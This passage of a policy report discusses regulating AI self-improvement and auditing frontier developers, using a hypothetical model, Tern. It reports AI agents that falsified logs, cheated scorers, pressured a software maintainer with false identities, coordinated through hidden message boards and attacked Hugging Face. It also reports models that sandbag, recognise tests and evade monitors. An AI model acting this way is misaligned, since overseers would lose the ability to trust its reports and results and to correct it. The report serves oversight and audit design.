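If the exponent a is 0.3 and the chips stay the same, 12 times as much effective labour multiplies the pace by 12⁰·³, or about 2.1, and the staff's estimates agree with METR's doubling. If a is 0.5, the pace rises by a factor of 3.5. Nobody has measured this exponent well enough to choose between these results, so an agency shouldn't convert staff estimates into a pace of progress this way.

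Anthropic was less certain in private than its August statement suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The same closeness to 2 led METR to calculate 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

An agency could reduce these disputes by separately recording the share of AI-led work, the results on research tasks and the pace of progress. A sharp rise in AI-led work could then trigger an inspection before the pace of progress doubles. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident about this. An agency that waited for a sustained doubling might therefore have little time left to respond.

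### A limit on capability growth

The SAFE draft would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. The limit could apply whatever the cause of the growth, so an auditor would not have to work out how much of a doubling came from automation. But the auditor would need comparable scores for successive models, including unreleased ones, and a developer might put less effort into the tests to make growth look slower.

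Measurement error is a serious problem over short periods. Suppose the limit is 20 points a year, Northmere's true growth is 15, and each test has an error of 3 points either way. Two tests six months apart should show a rise of 7.5 points, but the errors combine to about 4.2. Doubling the result to get an annual rate could give anything from 6.5 to 23.5, so the agency might find Northmere over the limit when it is complying. Testing over a full year would halve the error in the annual rate, but by then the company could have trained several more models.

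Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent its creation. To prevent a large jump, CAISI would have to restrict training based on a forecast, and a developer could reasonably object that the forecast was wrong.

### California's proposed cap on compute

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let California cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share used by AIs doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

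The podcast host Rob Wiblin supports the cap but warns that companies could relabel their work to get around it. For example, if Tern designs 500 experiments and an engineer approves them all with one click, Northmere might call them human research. The definition would also have to specify which chips count. Suppose Northmere has 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 run Tern while it plans experiments and 20,000 run the experiments it planned. The AI-run share is 1 percent if only the chips running Tern count, and 21 percent if those running its experiments count too.

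Auditors could check the total against electricity bills and the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips. Those records identify the account that started each job, but auditors would still have to sample the jobs and ask who designed them. They should record the number of chips as well as the share, because under a 10 percent cap, a company that doubled its chips could double its AI-run research without breaking the rule. Better algorithms would also let it do more research on each chip.

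None of this is law. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the plan and named parts of it, but did not mention the cap. Wiblin thinks it could be challenged in court over free speech and California's reach beyond its borders. An ordinary law passed next year would not take effect until January 2028, though the legislature could act sooner with a two-thirds majority or in a special session.

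### Amodei's waiting period

In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to give people time to study the model first, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and exempted safety work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

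An auditor would need to know when the wait starts. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so Northmere could use a nearly finished Tern before declaring its training complete. A safer rule would start the wait at the last saved version and bar the use of earlier versions too. The auditor would also have to check that exempt safety research really was safety research, because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful for building its successor.

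The wait would delay development by less than its full length, because the company could keep using its old model. If a new Tern would make Northmere's research 1.5 times as fast, 60 days with the old version would produce as much as 40 days with the new one, so the wait would set the company back 20 days. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delay would be less than 5 days. But if the new version would make research 10 times as fast, a 60-day wait would set the company back 54 days. The rule would therefore slow a sudden jump much more than a series of small improvements.

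Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, says the proposed waits would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. A 90-day study would help only if researchers knew what to look for and the agency had the power to extend the wait when they found it.

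### Competition between developers

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A law that covered every American developer would remove much of this disadvantage, but not the competition from China. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 20-day wait for each of three model generations would total 60 days, or about a third of a six-month lead.

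Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining who would control those officials, and that large developers would write rules that shut out newcomers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts Anthropic's commitment because the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. These objections are reasons for limits on the agency and public scrutiny of the companies' lobbying, but they don't show that a waiting period would fail.

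A limit could also punish companies for measuring themselves honestly. If a developer that reports a doubling must slow down while one that keeps poor records may continue, neither has a reason to investigate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers. They are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. If a slowdown becomes necessary, they would set thresholds in advance and encourage companies that cross them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI.

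Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argued in February that policymakers could not yet design good technical standards and should instead have auditors verify whether developers follow their own safety plans. An agency could start with these audits while collecting computing logs and scores for unreleased models. Several years of these records would give it the baseline it would need to enforce a limit on growth.

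## What test results cannot show

All three of Tern's marks depend on tests, and a test is much better evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. Tern locked the patient records in the practice hospital, which shows that it can. If it had failed, the agency would have learned only that this version didn't succeed in those attempts with the tools and instructions it had. Other testers might have got better results from it, or it might have recognised the test and held back.

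This matters most for the lowest marks. If Northmere scored 1 on every criterion, it would avoid most of the agency's requirements, and the usual evidence for a 1 is a list of tasks the model failed.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Suppose Northmere's staff give Tern basic hacking tools and ten attempts, and it never gets into the network. A criminal group with the same model might spend a month building better tools and then get in on the first day. Northmere benefits from a low score, so it has little reason to do that work itself.

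The wording of a question can also affect a model's score. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It found that using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The best and worst models were only 0.13 apart, so a fixed set could easily put some of them in the wrong order. An agency could make the same mistake by giving every developer's model the same instructions, even though that sounds fair.

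The agency can keep improving its tools and instructions until the score stops rising, but the score may have stopped rising only because the agency's staff have run out of ideas.

### Recognising a test

Li and colleagues showed models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session about 89 percent of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

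These scores don't show how often a model notices, without being asked, that it is being tested. Testers usually look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes while working through a problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI results that show why this method is unreliable. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 percent. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests far less often.

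### How recognition changes behaviour

A model's test results can differ from its behaviour in real use, although a model that notices a test may still behave as usual. In November, two OpenAI researchers published a comparison of how six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of the company's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

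The models' behavior seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it was a test. They respected the warning 61.3 percent of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The real cases matched the test only approximately, and six models are too few for a general conclusion.

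Other results suggest the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in an exercise designed to tempt them to cheat. When the instructions said that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

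When Anthropic damped Opus 4.6's internal signals of being tested, some misbehaviour rose modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to the passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic concluded that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. But it also suggested that wondering about a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the model would show the same caution with real users.

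For a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an agency can't correct the score, because it doesn't know whether test awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous.

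*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's behaviour because the model appeared to recognise the test. A less drastic option would be to publish the result with its conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that all audit findings state their assumptions. For Tern, the agency could list the tools, the number of attempts and how often the model seemed to notice the test.

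### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this on its own, or a dishonest developer could train it to fail certain tests.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) examined whether testers could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests unless given a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by studying the models' answers, varying their instructions and reading their internal states. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

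Five models and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate. The contest also resembles a case where a developer sets out to deceive an auditor, so it provides little evidence of how often models underperform on their own. A model that devised its own strategy might be easier to catch because it might write the strategy down, or harder to catch because it might adapt.

Psychologists have a check for people who fake memory loss. On a multiple-choice test of 100 four-option questions, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, since guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand tests. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the idea to small language models, but those told to underperform did not avoid the correct answers. So although a very low score is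 suspicious, a score near 25 doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

### Saturated tests

A test also loses its value when most good models pass it. If Tern and a rival both solve all 20 problems, the agency can't tell which is better, or how either would do on harder problems. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the agency can conclude only that the ability is "not ruled out", as Anthropic did with its quick biology tests.

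A very hard test scored only as pass or fail does not distinguish a model that completes 31 of 32 steps from one that completes 2, because both fail. The agency should record how many steps each model completes, so that it can see when a model is close to passing.

### What ten attempts can establish

Even a good test leaves uncertainty from chance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. A 95 percent Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true success rate behind a small sample like this. For an observed share p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, it is

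centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, p is 0.3, the centre is about 0.36 and the half-width is about 0.25. The interval runs from 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10, it runs from 31 to 83 percent.

The two intervals overlap between 31 and 60 percent, so both versions could have the same true rate. Intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is probably real. But if the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would split those successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37 percent of the time. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each version to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

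### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

The same method applies to harmful behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

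Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.4 percent. This overall rate does not show the difference between models. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Sol's unsanctioned actions all came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Result | Share | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models, 10 of 122 runs | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
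| Mythos 5, 9 of 43 runs | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1 of 35 runs | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |

If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. That calculation and the intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The uncertainty is therefore greater than the table shows.

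The figures also come from an unusual set-up. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible without exceeding the agent's scope, though agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. A customer using the same models with filters on might see a much lower rate, while a developer's own researchers, who may also work with fewer restrictions, could see a rate closer to AISI's.

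### The rule of three

Suppose instead that Tern completes 300 runs without a harmful action. If its true rate of harmful actions is p per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 300 runs without a harmful action put the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions at about 3/300, or 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If Northmere's customers ran Tern a million times a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 harmful actions a day. In AISI's exercise, the other five models had 44 clean runs between them, so even if they all had the same rate, that rate could be nearly 7 percent.

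Testers would need about 3 million clean runs to support a rate of one in a million. If each run took an hour, 1,000 copies of Tern running at once would need about four months. The aircraft manufacturer's 3 billion flight hours came from the same rule. Engineers can divide an aircraft into parts with known failure rates, but nobody knows how to do that with Tern.

Running one scenario 300 times shows roughly how high the failure rate could be in that scenario, but the model might fail every time in another that nobody thought to include.

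### When the model adapts to the test

The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure is the same in the test as in real use. Suppose Tern recognises 90 percent of tests and never takes a harmful action in those. Of 300 clean runs, only about 30 then show how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its chance of failure in real use is therefore 3/30, or 10 percent, instead of 1 percent.

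If Tern recognised every test, even 3 million clean runs would be consistent with any failure rate in real use. More runs reduce the error from chance, but not the error from Tern behaving differently when it recognises a test. To correct for that error, the agency would have to know how often Tern recognised a test, which Tern's output might not show.

### Training the model during the test

In Taylor and colleagues' contest, fine-tuning, or further training on examples, was the most effective remedy. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every model that was deliberately underperforming. It also improved some of the models that weren't, so the testers still couldn't tell the two groups apart. That hardly matters for a capacity-for-harm mark, because the agency wants to know the most a model can do, regardless of why it did worse before.

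The testers need a correct demonstration, though, and one may not exist for a new kind of weapon or an unknown software flaw. Their success may also partly reflect how the models were made, since abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to restore than those a model hides through a strategy of its own. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to resist a different kind of training, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Those models kept their biosecurity and AI research abilities hidden, although monitoring could detect that they were resisting. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to test whether a model tends to behave well, because it can change the behaviour the agency is trying to measure.

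### Reading internal states

Examining a model's internal activity avoids having to trust its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple readings of this activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. But a reading can detect a difference between two sets of prompts without showing that the model recognised any particular test.

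Donnelly and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity can reveal that it recognises a test. They trained an open model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then used three kinds of internal reading to predict when the symbol would appear. The best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and on one set none did clearly better than guessing. The study used one model and fairly obvious clues, so subtler recognition could be harder to detect. For now, an agency could use such readings as a reason to investigate, but not to certify that a model was unaware of the test.

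### Monitoring after release

OpenAI wrote on 3 December that it wants to know how models behave "across far more situations than we can ever test", according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Monitoring a model after release covers some of those situations, and it records real use rather than an artificial set-up that the model could notice. It can prevent the first serious incident only if it blocks the action in time, and it doesn't cover stolen copies of the model.

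Monitors also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well outsiders can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks.

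These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agency should want to confirm it with evidence that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning, such as records of what the model did to files and accounts.

Future models could be even harder to monitor. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they were worried about Astra's "looped" design, which lets a model process information repeatedly before writing anything. They were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

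OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour that ordinary tests and monitoring miss. According to Infobae, these agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search can prove that a fault exists, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in real use. A search that finds nothing may only mean that the auditors had too little time or access.

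### Safety margins

A safety buffer below the threshold can allow for some of this uncertainty. Suppose the agency gives a 3 for harm to any model that can complete a certain practice attack at least half the time, and Tern succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The top of the interval is 60 percent, which is above the threshold, so the agency should record a 3 as "not ruled out". If Tern instead succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the top would be 40 percent, and chance alone would no longer be a good reason for the higher score.

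The agency needs a separate margin for weak elicitation. If better tools had raised earlier models' success rates by up to 20 percentage points, the agency could add 20 points to Tern's 40%, and it would again be unable to rule out a 3. It could base that margin on its records of how much scores rise when a second team repeats a test. But those records would include only the abilities that the second team drew out, and a model that deliberately underperformed could be hiding much more than 20 points.

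## Auditing the company: access, evidence and safeguards

If Northmere had trained Tern to fail certain tests, the agency might never find out by running more of them. It could find out from Northmere's training records or from an engineer who worked on the model. An auditor with access to both could also find problems unrelated to the model's abilities, such as two hundred people being able to copy its weights.

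### The steps of an audit

| Step | Access the auditor needs | What could go unseen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of every model, including unreleased ones, and records of all the company's chips | A more dangerous model than the one on sale |
| Document request | Original test results, launch decisions and incident reports | Bad results that the company left out |
| Interviews | A full staff list and private conversations | Written rules that nobody follows |
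| Technical tests | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on and off | Abilities that the filters conceal |
| Security checks | Access logs and permission to attempt a theft | People or programs that can reach the weights |
| Internal use | Permissions and activity logs of the company's own agents | Dangerous work that no customer sees |
| Findings and reply | The company's written comments on a draft | The auditor's own factual errors |
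| Remediation | A return visit with the same access | Fixes that exist only on paper |

Northmere would probably suggest limiting the audit to Tern as sold. Brundage and colleagues warn that this risks an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. The public version could be well protected while a hospital chain uses one with fewer filters and Northmere's researchers use one with none.

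Computing records can help an auditor find models that the company hasn't listed. Suppose Northmere has 100,000 chips and can account for only 92 percent of their time. The missing time is equivalent to 8,000 chips running full-time. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they could do about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days and train a second Tern in six months. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as broken machines, but Northmere should be able to provide it.

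The auditor should choose which documents to read. If Northmere's managers overruled the safety staff in 10 of the last 100 launch decisions, a random sample of 20 decisions would include at least one of those cases about nine times in ten. If Northmere chose the 20, it could easily leave out all of those cases.

Interviews help the auditor find out whether people follow the written procedure. For example, the launch file might contain the head of safety's approval, dated Monday, but she might tell the auditor that she didn't see the test results until Wednesday.

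In the technical tests, the auditor repeats a sample of Northmere's own evaluations to check that the company ran them as it described. The auditor also compares the tested model's answers with those customers get, in case Northmere has supplied a different model.

To check security, a tester with an ordinary engineer's account could try to send an 800-gigabyte dummy file, the size of Tern's weights, to an outside machine. If nobody notices the transfer, Northmere can't rely on its staff to notice a real theft. The auditor should test the company's own AI agents in the same way, because an agent that writes Northmere's code may have wider permissions than any customer's agent.

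Northmere then sees a draft of the findings and can correct factual errors, but the auditor decides what to conclude. Brundage and colleagues want the final report to state what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, and how confident it is. The board and sometimes the regulator would get the full version, and the public would get a redacted one. If Northmere refuses without a good reason to hand over its access logs, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, which is called an adverse inference.

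After Northmere reports that it has fixed a problem, the auditor has to check the fix. Northmere might remove 190 engineers from the list of people who can copy the weights but leave in place a shared password that all of them know.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

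| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor should catch | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious safety failures | Abilities that are hard to draw out, unlisted models, deliberate deception |
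| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, company records, interviews in several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Elaborate deception that compromises the monitoring or hardware |
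| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

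An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. This assumption makes favorable findings less reliable than unfavorable ones, because Northmere has a reason to hide weaknesses but no reason to invent them. An agency should therefore be quicker to impose a restriction after an AAL-2 audit than to lift one. If lying to the agency were a crime, it could also learn more than a private auditor from the same access.

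### The Hugging Face breach

The investigation of the July 2026 breach shows how much depends on the access a company grants. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve as designed, and agents stuck on those looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked.

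METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could establish. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also talked in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis, an amount within the estimated cost range of an entire AAL-1 audit.

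OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, agreed seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the planned fixes. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat.

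Within those limits, METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, which is a serious problem for anyone who audits from logs. A transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. The cases METR found were small, obvious attempts, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. An auditor should want a second set of logs, on a system that the agents can't reach.

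METR learned of the successful falsification only on its third visit. Until then it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a sample of messages from the board, tried to find the agents that wrote them, and realised that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the original transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, in which METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have missed one of its most important findings.

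The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them. Sol was also one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. METR found that it made errors and described the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled METR. Another company's model would be a useful check, though OpenAI might refuse to send its records to a competitor.

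OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Those earlier incidents were outside METR's scope, but an auditor of the company would probably start by asking when OpenAI's staff noticed them and why the July exercises still allowed such use. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would include running all the models involved and searching the training data for similar incidents.

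METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. An agency that could demand access would have less reason to worry. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI, who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal investigator that can compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident, as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a plane crash. The law would set clear triggers for opening an investigation and protect certain confidential information.

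### Ratings made from outside

Existing private ratings rely on much less access than METR had. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the published safety plans of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. On each criterion, a company could score from 0 percent, if its plan didn't mention the subject, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. A promise that the company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may consider" it.

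Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI got 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues based the criteria on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores were likely for such a young field. But a company that matched the best existing plan on each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most developers could do much better by copying their competitors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

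One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't show how closely separate teams would agree. The team published its reasons and supporting quotations for every score, so a company can challenge the scores. The paper also discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the plan of G42, which came third.

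These scores measure a company's documents, so a company can score well for a promise it breaks. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index also covers some conduct, including safety benchmark results, outside testing and how companies respond to incidents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic got the highest overall score, 2.66 (C+), and Mistral the lowest, 0.33 (F). Each expert graded only some of the domains and chose how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the experts agreed.

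All six domains count equally towards the overall score. A company could improve its grade for information sharing from a D to a B without making any model safer. It would gain two points in that domain and a third of a point overall, which is about one step on the letter scale.

The institute could not verify what companies told it. It did not rate how well they protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish that information. Its ratings of safety plans also drew on SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so their agreement with Stelling and colleagues' scores is not fully independent confirmation.

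OpenAI led the index's risk assessment domain, largely because of its broad evaluations and outside testing. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The domain's indicators credit companies for running dangerous tests but don't measure whether the companies can contain them.

Neither rating estimates the chance or size of a harm, so neither measures risk. An agency could reasonably use a bad score to decide which company to question first.

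### Safety cases

An agency could ask Northmere for a safety case instead of scoring the company against a list. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments for frontier AI: that the model cannot cause the harm, that the safeguards would prevent it, and that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

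Suppose Northmere wants to sell its model, Tern, to hospitals and argues that its filters stop nine attacks in ten, that no outsider can get the weights, and that staff respond to alarms within an hour. It has good test results for the filters and the response time, but only a written policy for the weights. Northmere would score two out of three on a checklist, but its argument would fail as a safety case because someone who stole the weights could use Tern without the filters or the alarms.

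The usual objection to relying on a company's own safety argument is that it can be persuasive but weak. If the argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. A reader who finds each claim convincing could easily miss this. The company also chooses what to argue and may leave out a danger it hasn't thought of.

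In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it had missed the fire risk, and that the people responsible for the case had largely assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

An agency could guard against this by paying a second team to write the best case against release. It could also require Northmere to state in advance what evidence would make it withdraw each claim. A checklist would still be useful for basic requirements, such as a working emergency number, because a company shouldn't be able to argue for an exemption from those. An AAL-2 auditor would verify most or all of the safety case, but an AAL-1 auditor would still have to take Northmere's word for much of the evidence.

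### Trade secrets and the auditor's copies

Northmere has good reason to worry about what auditors take away. In the earlier example, the chance of someone stealing Tern's weights was 10 percent a year. If an auditor kept a second copy with a 5 percent chance of theft, the chance of someone stealing at least one copy would rise to 14.5 percent. The auditor should therefore test Tern on Northmere's machines whenever possible.

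However, Northmere could then watch the tests and train its next model on the questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments that protect the company's secrets from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Anthropic and AISI have tried PySyft, software for this purpose, on chips that keep data sealed off during processing, but only with small systems that no customers were using.

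Some of a developer's secrets are in documents rather than model weights. Companies negotiating a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that reads the sensitive files and stays out of decisions where the contents could create a conflict of interest. An auditor of AI developers could do the same, so that the people who learn Northmere's training methods don't later inspect its closest rival.

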